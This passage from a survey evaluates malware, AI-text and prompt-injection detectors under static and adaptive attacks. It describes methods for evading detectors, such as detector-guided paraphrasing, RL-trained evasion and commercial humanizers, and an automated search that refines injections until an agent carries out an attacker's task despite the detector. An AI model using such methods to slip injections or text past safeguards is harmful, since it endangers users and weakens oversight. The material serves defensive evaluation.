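Some of the robustness scores are probably too high. BBDnn reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, so Ponte and colleagues suggest it may have done well partly because much of the added content lay beyond that point. Attacking the 24 variants directly was impractical, so they tested them only with files made to evade other detectors. The score is also an average over altered files, which is less strict than the all-or-nothing count that Granese and colleagues used for images.

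Another experiment suggests why networks that read raw bytes are fragile. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained MalConv on Windows files and got an AUC of 0.99999, with 99.9% detection at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Canale then retrained it without any of the harmless programs built with one common set of development tools. On those programs the AUC was still 0.958, but the network detected no malware at a 1% false-positive rate. It scored 18% of the unfamiliar harmless files above 0.999, so no usable threshold could separate them from malware. A detector using expert-chosen features kept an AUC of 0.9996 and caught 99.2% of the malware. Neither detector was under attack, and MalConv had apparently learned to recognise the development tools as much as the malware.

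### Malicious scripts and surface features

Language models can make a similar mistake. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) examines two models that classify PowerShell scripts, short programs used to administer Windows computers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a general-purpose model, while Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct has the same design but was trained further on cybersecurity text. On a standard comparison, the specialised model scored 100% and the general one 95.3%.

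Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts that the models had classified correctly, without changing what the scripts did. The rewrites hid keywords, assembled text while the script ran, ran commands indirectly or changed capital letters. The specialised model missed 19 of 153 rewritten scripts and the general model missed none. All 19 misses were among the 26 scripts in six narrow groups of rewrites. Each group had only four to six scripts, so the results show particular weaknesses but do not give a reliable overall miss rate.

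The specialised model did better on the standard test because it classified harmless scripts more accurately, while the general model gave malicious scripts more strongly malicious scores. Fetterman did not compare the models at equal false-positive rates, so the general model may have caught more rewrites partly because it flags scripts more readily.

There is also direct evidence that the specialised training changed how the model treats particular commands. Fetterman neutralised the suspicious command names inside each model and measured the change in its confidence that a script was malicious. For one family of commands, the general model became less confident, as expected, but the specialised model became more confident. Rewrites in that family later evaded the specialised model. The check needs no rewritten scripts, so it takes little effort to run before deployment. However, it singled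 out only this family, and the specialised model also missed rewrites in others.

Telling the specialised model to judge a script's overall purpose fixed the misses for one type of rewrite but raised misses from 5 to 12 on 43 scripts with changed capitalisation.

### How detectors decay over time

Even if no one attacks it, a malware detector gets worse as software changes. Standard tests often miss this because they split a collection of programs at random. The detector then trains on some programs that are newer than those in the test, possibly including later versions of the same malware.

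*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi et al., 2018) sets three rules for a realistic test. All training apps must be older than all test apps. Within each test period, both the harmless and the malicious apps must come from that period. The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use, which the paper estimates at about 10% for Android.

TESSERACT applied its evaluation rules to 129,728 Android apps, training detectors on apps from 2014 and testing them on apps from the next two years. Drebin's F1 fell from 0.91 with a random split to 0.58, and MaMaDroid's fell from 0.83 to 0.32. MaMaDroid had scored 0.97 with a random split and 90% malware, close to the conditions behind its published F1 of 0.99.

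To summarise performance over N periods, they proposed the area under time, or AUT. If f(k) is the F1 (or another measure) in period k, then:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2

Over 24 months, the AUT was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network using Drebin's features. MaMaDroid scored lowest even though it had the best F1 of the three in the original papers. Ponte and colleagues object that AUT weights every month equally, however few programs it contains, so their own measure weights each period by size.

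*Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) found that the three rules are not enough. Five detectors all had higher F1 scores on one data set than on another, although both covered the same years and followed the rules. One reason for unstable results is what the paper calls temporal luck. The MalScan detector had an AUT between 0.42 and 0.83 on one dataset, depending on the training year. The paper recommends repeating the test for several training years and reporting the mean and standard deviation.

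The source of the apps had an even larger effect. When harmless apps came from Google Play and malware came from other stores, the strongest detector had an F1 of 0.94. Swapping the sources in the test set reduced its F1 to 0.08. The detector had learned to tell the stores apart, as in the smaller experiment by Arp and colleagues described earlier.

AUC can hide much of the decay. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collected 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained detectors only on those from 2013. The table shows the results for one detector, which uses decision trees on features similar to Drebin's.

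| Test apps | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.36 | 0.84 |

Between the first and last rows, F1 fell by more than half, while AUC fell by 0.14 despite a slight rise at the end. Results varied widely from year to year. A new threshold may recover part of the loss in F1.

### General change and attacks on one detector

New versions of Android and new programming tools affect all developers, and may explain some of these declines. Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps had changed more than malicious ones since 2013, especially in how their functions call one another. The malware authors whose apps are in these collections were also not trying to beat the researchers' detectors, most of which they could never have used. A test on later apps is therefore still a static test, although a better one than a random split.

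Malware changes partly in response to detectors in general. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and keep editing until no scanner flags them. This is an adaptive attack on the commercial scanners, and it affects a new detector only to the extent that the detector relies on the same clues.

*EXE-Bench* shows that resistance to general change does not imply resistance to a direct attack. NGramConv had the second-best score for stability over time, 0.70, but a robustness score of 0.06.

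Retraining is the usual remedy for changes that aren't aimed at a particular detector, and it works fairly well. Kamol and colleagues used a method that picks 400 new apps a month for experts to label, and kept F1 at 0.87 for 2016–2017 and 0.71 for 2018–2025. But an attacker targeting a particular detector only has to search again after each update, and the attacks in *EXE-Bench* needed no more than 500 queries per file.

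The labels in these collections add another bias. Pendlebury et al. and Kamol et al. both counted an app as harmless if no antivirus engine on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, had flagged it. Malware that evades every engine is therefore labeled harmless, and catching it counts as a false positive.

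## Detectors of machine-written text: paraphrasing and false accusations

Someone who passes off a language model's essay as their own can alter it more freely to evade detection than a malware developer can alter a program, because almost any sentence can be rephrased in many ways that keep its meaning and read well. False alarms are also more serious for text detectors. Someone who wrote their own essay may be accused of cheating, while a malware scanner's false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time.

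### How text detectors work

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so its output tends to be more predictable than human writing. Some detectors measure this predictability with a second language model. DetectGPT, released in 2023, makes small changes to a passage and checks how much less probable the passage becomes. The drop is usually larger for machine-written text. GPTZero, a commercial detector, measures how surprising the words are and how much that varies over the text. Others, such as Pangram, are neural networks trained on examples of human and machine writing. Watermarking requires the language model's developer to make the model slightly favour certain words according to a secret pattern that a detector can later look for.

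General-purpose language models can now detect machine-written text too. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues compared several of them with the detector Pangram on 36,427 documents in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given only a simple prompt, caught 97% of fully machine-written texts, the same share as Pangram. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English, and Pangram flagged none. One member of the team works at the company that makes Pangram.

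### What a false alarm costs

In May 2026, a writer who later won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize was accused of using AI. Desai and colleagues recount that *Granta*, the magazine that had published the story, investigated by asking the chatbot Claude and was widely mocked for it. The writer was cleared of misconduct.

A student might submit 40 essays over a degree. If each honest essay has an independent 1% chance of setting off the detector, the detector will wrongly flag about a third of honest students at least once. The share falls to 18% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and to about 0.4% at a rate of 0.01%. In practice, the detector would probably flag the same people repeatedly, because some writing styles look more like machine text than others. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026) makes this argument about people writing in a second language, whose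 academic prose is predictable because it relies on recurring features.

The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays applicants submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both detectors very rarely labelled these essays "AI". But GPTZero can also label a text "mixed", and it reports its confidence. Counting mixed labels and less confident verdicts as flags raised its false-positive rate about tenfold.

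### Paraphrasing in 2023

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built DIPPER, a language model that rewords whole paragraphs, for *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They trained it on novels with more than one English translation, treating the translations as paraphrases of each other. They used it to reword machine-written passages of about 300 tokens (words or parts of words). The table shows results for passages from GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, with the heaviest rewording and each detector set to a 1% false-positive rate.

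| Detector | Detection before rewording | Detection after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 57% |
| DetectGPT | 70% | 5% |
| OpenAI's text classifier | 22% | 15% |
| GPTZero, 2023 version | 14% | 1% |

94% of the reworded passages were at least as close in meaning to the original as human paraphrases typically are, according to an automatic measure. Krishna and colleagues fixed the false-positive rate instead of reporting AUC because a detector should almost never flag human writing. They thought even a 1% rate was probably too high in practice.

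Most of these detectors were weak even before paraphrasing. At a 1% false-positive rate, DetectGPT detected none of the unparaphrased text from the larger GPT-3.5. DIPPER also paraphrased each passage only once, without consulting a detector, so the test was static. Krishna and colleagues point out that an attacker with access to the detector could generate several paraphrases and pick one that it misses.

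They also proposed a defence in which the company running a language model stores everything the model writes and checks whether a submitted text closely matches any of it. With 15 million stored passages, this caught 97% of reworded passages in the style of books and 80% of those in the style of Wikipedia, at a 1% false-positive rate. However, only the model's operator can run the check, storing users' texts raises privacy concerns, and the method doesn't cover models that people run on their own computers.

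Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, reworded passages several times in a row. Detection of a watermark fell from 99.3% to 9.7% at a 1% false-positive rate, and the accuracy of the stored-text defence fell from 100% to below 60%. The repeated rewording did some damage to the passages, though human raters gave 70% of those reworded with DIPPER one of the top two scores for preserving the content. The team also showed that an attacker could deliberately cause false alarms by querying the model to learn its watermark's pattern, then writing text by hand that the detector would attribute to the model.

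### A limit on the AUC of any detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every detector, however good. It depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing. Let M be the probability distribution of machine-written texts and H that of human-written ones. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that M and H give to the same set of texts:

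TV(M, H) = max over all sets of texts A of |M(A) − H(A)|

TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. At any threshold, a detector flags some set of texts. Its TPR is the probability of that set under M, and its FPR is the probability under H, so the two cannot differ by more than TV:

TPR ≤ min(FPR + TV, 1)

The area under this highest possible ROC curve gives the bound on AUC:

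AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine-written text is 0.2, the AUC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The limit is more severe at a usable threshold, since no detector could catch more than 21% of machine-written texts at a 1% false-positive rate.

The proof holds for any two distributions, but it doesn't show that TV is small. Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as language models improved, and noted that someone could train a model to imitate a particular group of writers. Their evidence came from simulated data and rough estimates, because TV is very hard to measure for whole texts.

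By the same inequality, a detector that catches 97% of machine text at a false-positive rate of 0.01% implies a TV of at least about 0.97. So by Desai and colleagues' figures, the machine-written texts in their collection were still very different from the human ones. But rewriting changes the distribution M, so the detector's results on ordinary output don't carry over to rewritten text.

### More text from the same source

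Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but object to applying it to one text at a time. Someone checking whether a social media account is a bot can look at hundreds of posts. If n independent texts all come from the same source, the TV between a human collection and a machine one approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, unless M and H are identical. The number of texts needed to reach a given AUC is of the order of

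n ≈ (1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUC))

so halving TV means collecting about four times as many.

Suppose that 60% of a bot's posts end in a question, compared with 40% of a person's, and that nothing else distinguishes them. The total variation distance (TV) is 0.2, and the best possible AUC for a single post is 0.60. With 100 independent posts, the AUC rises to 0.998. Flagging every account with at least 52 posts that end in a question would catch 96% of bots at a false-positive rate of about 1%.

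The reply is compatible with the original theorem, which also applies to a collection of texts, with a larger total variation distance. But the reply assumes that all the texts have the same source and, in its simplest form, that they are independent. Sentences in an essay are related to each other, and Chakraborty and colleagues' version for dependent texts requires more sentences. A teacher may have only one short essay that the student partly wrote. The proof's ideal detector also requires knowing both distributions, and a real attacker can keep changing one of them.

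Chakraborty and colleagues raised a simple classifier's AUC from 0.73 to 0.97 by giving it two passages instead of one. Rewording reduced another detector's performance by about 15%, although longer texts still helped. The stored-text defence avoids the bound differently, because the operator's record contains information that the text alone does not.

### The Chicago study and false-positive caps

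The strongest evidence for commercial detectors comes from *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago study. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and had four language models write passages of similar length and content. They then tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one based on the RoBERTa network. The table shows the range of AUCs across genres and models, and the error rates at a threshold of 0.5.

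| Detector | AUC | Human text flagged | Machine text missed, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.998–1.000 | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.960–1.000 | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.984–1.000 | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| RoBERTa | 0.40–0.78 | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, although its AUC for that model was at least 0.984 in every genre. It almost always scored machine-written passages higher than human ones, but many of those scores were still below the threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold solves this problem. For novels, where its AUC on Claude's passages was 0.9999, a threshold of 0.003 reduced the misses to 0.2% and flagged 0.25% of human passages.

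Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first set a cap on the share of human writing that may be wrongly flagged as machine-written. It then adjusts every detector to stay within that cap and compares how much machine text each one misses. All the detectors could roughly meet the caps, but only Pangram met a cap of 0.5% without losing much detection. GPTZero and Originality.ai did poorly under the strictest cap, 0.01%, and much better at 1%.

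These comparisons are useful, but the study is too small to confirm a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, since one false alarm among 1,992 passages is 0.05%. Jabarian and Imas also chose the thresholds on the same passages they tested on, so an institution applying those thresholds to new text might exceed its cap.

### Whether a rewriting tool is an adaptive attack

The Chicago study also tested the detectors on text from StealthGPT, a commercial "humanizer" that rewrites machine text to look human. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages and missed slightly more of the short ones. Originality.ai missed about 5% of longer passages and up to 21% of shorter ones, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most categories.

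Developers of humanizers have good reason to tune them against popular detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Undetectable AI, offers a refund if a detector flags its output. But the Chicago test used StealthGPT's default settings, with no feedback from the detectors under test, so it was at most an indirect adaptive attack, aimed at whichever detectors the tool's developers had considered. The test fairly represents a student who pays for a humanizer and submits the result, but not the stronger attack of a student who checks the result with a detector and tries again.

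Either company can also change its product at any time. Jabarian and Imas expect an arms race and recommend regular public audits.

### Rewriting optimised against detectors

In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) used a detector's scores to steer a language model as it reworded a text. They tested the results on eight detectors, using 2,000 machine-written and 2,000 human texts. The table gives the AUC for four of the eight, with the detection rate at 1% false positives in brackets. A RoBERTa detector guided the rewriting, so the attack had no access to any of the four.

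| Detector | Original machine text | Ordinary rewording | Guided rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.975 (77%) | 0.970 (62%) | 0.769 (14%) |
| RADAR | 0.767 (12%) | 0.881 (14%) | 0.768 (4%) |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.666 (32%) | 0.873 (33%) | 0.338 (0.3%) |
| A watermark | 1.000 (100%) | 0.841 (30%) | 0.769 (13%) |

RADAR's developers trained it to withstand paraphrasing, and ordinary rewording made text easier for it to detect. Rewording guided by a detector cut RADAR's detection rate by about two thirds but left its AUC at its original level. When MAGE was the guiding detector, its own detection rate fell to 4.5%. A language model judge rated the quality of 87% of the guided versions 4 or 5 out of 5.

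These results don't contradict the Chicago study's findings on Pangram, because none of the eight detectors was a commercial product, and five of them caught less than a third of machine-written text at this threshold before any attack.

Later work trains the rewriting model to evade detectors. *StealthRL* (2026) rewards a model for low detector scores and tests it on two detectors not used in training. It assumes the attacker can see the scores but not the detector's internals. *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) sets a fixed requirement that the model preserve meaning, so it can't trade meaning for evasion, and reports strong evasion of five public detectors.

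*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) is more relevant to commercial products because it tests GPTZero and Pangram. Base models are language models not yet trained to behave as assistants. As the title indicates, their text tends to pass as human, possibly because detectors have learned to recognise the style of chatbots more than machine writing in general. The paper uses base models to build a rewriting tool.

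Asking a language model to imitate an author's style can help its text evade detectors, even when nobody has optimised the text against them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave three 2026 language models five passages by a known author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai missed at most 1% of the machine text produced with a basic prompt, but they missed 10%, 11% and 18% of the imitations, respectively. For imitations of scientific writing, they missed between 24% and 29%.

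### Light edits and humanized abstracts

Karr and colleagues tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half dated from 2013–2015, before modern language models, and the rest from 2023–2025. Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each abstract: one reworded from the abstract alone, one reworded with the full paper as context, and one written from the paper without seeing the abstract. They used a detection threshold of 0.5 throughout.

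Neither detector flagged any original abstract from 2013–2015. Pangram missed about 3% of the machine-written abstracts, and GPTZero missed about 15%. Karr and colleagues then ran every version through Undetectable AI, after which both detectors missed at least 96% of the machine-written or machine-edited abstracts.

On abstracts from 2013–2015, Pangram had an AUC of 0.98 for distinguishing the originals from versions reworded using only the abstract. At the 0.5 threshold, it flagged 64% of the reworded versions, but only 3% after Undetectable AI rewrote them. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning, so some that evaded detection may be of no use to someone trying to cheat.

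A university that bans all AI rewriting would want a flag rate above 64%, while one that allows help with wording would consider those flags false accusations. Jabarian and Imas suggest that a strict false-positive cap would make a detector unlikely to flag light assistance such as grammar correction. The results for the abstracts make this doubtful, since Pangram flagged most of the reworded versions but none of the originals. A cap measured on unaided writing doesn't limit flags on edited writing. However, Gemini was asked to make the abstract sound better and more human, which goes beyond correcting grammar.

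*Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites a test of two other detectors, both open-source. At a 1% false-positive rate, they caught 91–94% of directly generated text but only 15–31% of human text that a language model had rewritten.

### Where the results conflict

The table compares results for Pangram from four of these studies, which tested different versions of it.

| Study | Human text flagged | Unaltered machine text missed | Evasion method | Missed after evasion |
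|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 0% of 1,992 | 1–3% | StealthGPT | Few, mostly short passages |
| Epoch AI | 0% of 495 | 0% | Imitating an author | 10% |
| Karr and colleagues | 0% of 306 (2013–2015) | 3% | Undetectable AI | 97–98% |
| Desai and colleagues | 0% of 9,687 | 3% | Not compared here | Not compared here |

In the studies, Pangram rarely flagged older human writing and caught most unaltered machine text, but its results against humanizers differed sharply. Text length is unlikely to explain the difference, because in the Chicago study Pangram also did well on reviews shorter than the abstracts. The different tools and dates are a more likely reason, so a good result against one humanizer is weak evidence of how Pangram will do against the next.

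Karr and colleagues' figures for recent abstracts are harder to compare with the others because some of the flagged abstracts may have involved undisclosed AI use. Pangram flagged 15% of the unmodified abstracts from 2023–2025, with rates of 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Nobody knows how many of these were false alarms. Old texts avoid this uncertainty, but they don't show how often a detector will wrongly flag what people write today. None of the false-alarm figures in the table is specific to second-language writers.

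## Prompt-injection detectors: benchmark scores against adaptive attacks

A prompt injection has to get past the detector and still make a language model do what the attacker wants, whereas a reworded essay only has to pass as human writing. The usual target is an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as email, calendars and web browsers. The agent reads whatever its tools return, including text written by strangers. If a calendar invitation contains an instruction to forward the user's files, the agent may follow it, because a language model cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions in the material it reads. Researchers call this an indirect injection because the attacker never interacts with the agent directly.

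A prompt-injection detector can score each tool output before the agent reads it. If the score is above a threshold, the system drops the output or stops the task. Most of these detectors are small language models trained on examples of injections and harmless text, and developers can add one without changing the agent. A missed injection may let an attacker act with the user's permissions, and a false alarm can stop the user's task.

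### Fifteen detectors inside an agent

Developers usually choose a detector by its scores on public benchmarks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) checked whether those scores predict how well a detector works inside an agent. The study covered fifteen detectors, including Meta's Prompt Guard 2, several from the company Protect AI, and newer ones designed for agents. It also included two general-purpose language models as judges. Each judge read the user's request and a tool output, then answered whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for.

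To get tool outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu used AgentDojo, a simulated set of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks that comes with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model or any attacks, then planted attacks in places where an outsider could write and ran the same calls again. Liu counted an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. An earlier attempt had searched the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo changes the line breaks in long passages, so that search had labelled every output containing one of the attacks as harmless.

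The main AgentDojo test had 585 harmless and 432 injected outputs. The second test used τ-bench, an agent benchmark that simulates customer service. Liu took attacks from a separate collection, InjecAgent, and hid them in product names. The third test used BIPIA, a popular benchmark of emails, tables and programming answers with attacks inserted. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate for seven of the detectors. The last column shows how many attack-free AgentDojo tasks would have had at least one false alarm at the detector's default threshold.

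| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 28.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.1% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 69.1% |

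PIGuard was the best of the fifteen on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. To compare whole rankings, Liu used Kendall's rank correlation:

rank correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo it was 0.01. Of the 105 possible pairs of the 15 detectors, the two benchmarks put 53 in the same order and 52 in the opposite order, so a developer who chose between two detectors by BIPIA score would pick the one that ranked higher on AgentDojo only about half the time. Even between the two agent benchmarks, the correlation was only 0.28.

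PIGuard had an AUC of 0.83 on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it caught 73% of the injections but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs, a problem the AUC alone would not have revealed. Sheltron's AUC on AgentDojo rose from 0.86 to 0.91 when Liu gave it the user's request as well as the tool output, but its detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron may not have been trained for this use, which its developers had not documented.

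False-positive rates were much more consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks at the default thresholds. But false alarms on ordinary prose did not predict false alarms on tool outputs. Protect AI's version 2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 67% of τ-bench's. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a short message confirming a password change. AgentDojo tasks produce about 3.5 outputs each, so even a false-positive rate of 1% per output would stop roughly 3% of harmless tasks.

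The judges caught between 54% and 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best dedicated detectors. Some of these figures are imprecise. With 585 harmless outputs, a 1% false-positive rate allows about six false alarms, so a few unusual outputs can move the threshold a long way. One judge's 55% detection rate on AgentDojo has a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 75%. Liu also set each detector's threshold on the same outputs used to test it, which biases the results in the detectors' favor.

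### Training data that overlaps with the benchmark

PIGuard's developers published their training data, so Liu could search it for benchmark text. The training data contained 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, including 31% of the clean emails and 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA meant for training. It contained none of the attacks in the test half, and the 95.1% figure was measured only on those attacks.

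PIGuard's developers had therefore followed standard machine-learning practice. But both halves came from the same source and surrounded the attacks with the same kinds of emails and tables. Including the training-half attacks would have raised PIGuard's score only to 97.9%. Its BIPIA result measures how well it recognises material similar to its training data. Liu notes that Mozilla.ai had nevertheless relied on BIPIA in a 2025 comparison of open detectors to conclude that PIGuard was effective against indirect injections.

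The audit also found that PIGuard's training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts instead of text inside tool outputs. In τ-bench outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those it had not. In this small comparison, having seen the exact words of an attack did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

Horizon-Labs, the detector that did best on both agent benchmarks, apparently wasn't trained on their attacks. Liu searched five public data sets used to train it and found no attacks from any of the three benchmarks. Those data sets did contain injections planted in documents and tool responses, so the detector had been trained on inputs similar in form to those in the agent benchmarks. On BIPIA, where the form was different, it caught only 37.7% of attacks.

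The searches could find only exact copies, so they may have missed paraphrased attacks. PIGuard and Horizon-Labs were the only two of the fifteen with enough public training data to audit. For the others, a developer can't tell whether a high benchmark score reflects a general ability to detect attacks or training data that overlaps with the benchmark.

### Harmless text that looks like an attack

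Shire and Kim (2026) looked more closely at false alarms in *PIDS-Bench*. They trained three detectors on a collection of injections and harmless prompts, then tested them on 1,472 harmless inputs chosen to be difficult. These inputs discuss security, system prompts or how language models behave, without trying to change a model's behaviour. The team took 872 of them from public collections of conversations and instructions and wrote the other 600.

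| Detector | F1 | AUC | Ordinary harmless inputs flagged | Difficult harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency model | 0.966 | 0.994 | 5% | 41% |
| DistilBERT, a small neural network | 0.983 | 0.997 | 2% | 47% |
| DeBERTa, a larger one | 0.988 | 0.998 | 1% | 38% |

Shire and Kim tried every threshold and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the difficult inputs from public collections. The lowest flagging rates at that F1 were between 23% and 28%. Most of the errors also had scores well away from the threshold. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32% of the difficult inputs a score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

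Vocabulary seems to cause some of the false alarms. A baseline that used a simple list of suspicious phrases caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the main test but flagged 23% of the difficult harmless inputs. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on inputs the team had written, but many remained on inputs from public collections. As with PIGuard, training helped mainly with text that resembled the training examples.

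Shire and Kim built this test to be hard, and its false-positive rates do not predict how often a detector would interrupt an ordinary user. Those rates matter more for a company whose staff discuss computer security all day. Other groups' detectors also varied widely on these inputs. Protect AI's flagged 22% at its default threshold, and DeBERTa-PI flagged 80%.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on more realistic material in *BrowseSafe++*. They collected 38,675 web pages containing injections, most of which a working browser agent had encountered on real websites, and paired each page with a copy that had the injection removed. They asked sixteen general-purpose models to classify the pages, and trained their own small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on part of the collection. The first three columns below give results for the HTML versions of the pages. The last gives precision,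 calculated with the formula from the section on intrusion detection and assuming that one page in a thousand contains an attack.

| Detector | F1 | Harmless pages flagged | False alarms per genuine alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 0.98 | 1.4% | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.92 | 14.3% | 148 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.87 | 4.0% | 50 |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the general-purpose models, but Claude Opus 5.5 would raise about a third as many false alarms per attack caught. GPT-6 Astra scores higher on F1 because half the pages in the test contain attacks.

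BrowseSafe-Guard's lead warrants the same caution as PIGuard's, because its training and test pages came from one collection. That collection also began with pages that an existing classifier or a list of textual cues had flagged, so it lacks the injections that both missed, which a new detector would most need to catch.

### Attacks adapted to the agent

All the results so far come from static tests. Some recent papers describe stronger, adaptive attacks, but these attacks adapt to different things. Chen and colleagues gave an attacking program up to 64 attempts to redirect an agent. After each failure, one language model reviewed what the agent had done and another rewrote the injection. The original injections had succeeded on 0.5–4% of tasks, depending on the agent. The rewritten ones succeeded on 31% of tasks against the most resistant of the seven agents and 95% against the least resistant,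 averaging 78.79%.

That average measures how easily the attacker could redirect the agents. Measuring how often BrowseSafe-Guard missed an attack requires a separate test with the detector in place.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) studies detectors that monitor a language model's internal activity, and it uses "adaptive" in a similar sense. Its 2,000 attacks per model include some that the attacker strengthened after seeing how the target model behaved, but without seeing the detector's scores. These attacks are a harder static test for the detector because they are more likely to work if they get through, but nobody has tried to make them less detectable.

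### Automated search against four detectors

Nasr and colleagues, whose standard for adaptive testing appears in the first section, broke twelve defences. Four were detectors placed in front of an agent: Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

Their attack program refined its injections over repeated rounds. A language model read eight earlier attempts, with the feedback on each, and wrote a new injection. The program submitted it to the defended agent and recorded the agent's response and the detector's confidence score and decision. A second language model rated the attempt's progress from 1 to 10, and the program kept the most promising and varied attempts for the next round. It could make up to 800 queries for each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The program therefore had black-box access to the detector, with scores.

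An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's task. The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The fixed attack is a standard template supplied with AgentDojo.

| Detector | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
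| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard had a perfect score against the fixed attack but failed in 71% of scenarios against the search. It was still the most resistant of the four detectors, but with it in place the agent completed only 39% of the user's tasks, down from 74%. Liu's measurements also show that, at their default thresholds, PIGuard and Protect AI's version 2 would each have stopped well over half of AgentDojo's harmless tasks, while Prompt Guard 2 would have stopped almost none. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would stay as resistant if an operator tuned them to an acceptable false-positive rate. Liu's results support that doubt for PIGuard, which caught only 2% of AgentDojo injections at a 1% false-positive rate, even without an adaptive attacker.

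The success rates also depend on the agent. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios both without a detector and with Prompt Guard, and in 49% with PIGuard. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect the agent's own resistance to attacks more than the quality of the detector, so a fair test has to include the same agent without a detector.

### Five hundred human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed an injection into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again if the injection failed. Nobody told them which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, so they had less information about the detector than the search program had.

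The competition and the search overlapped on 29 scenarios, which covered all the defences tested on AgentDojo, not just the detectors. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and in each scenario at least one person succeeded.

The comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario independently, while the program had a single run. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75% of scenarios, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. The result is still bad for defenders, who have to withstand all the attackers, not just an average one.

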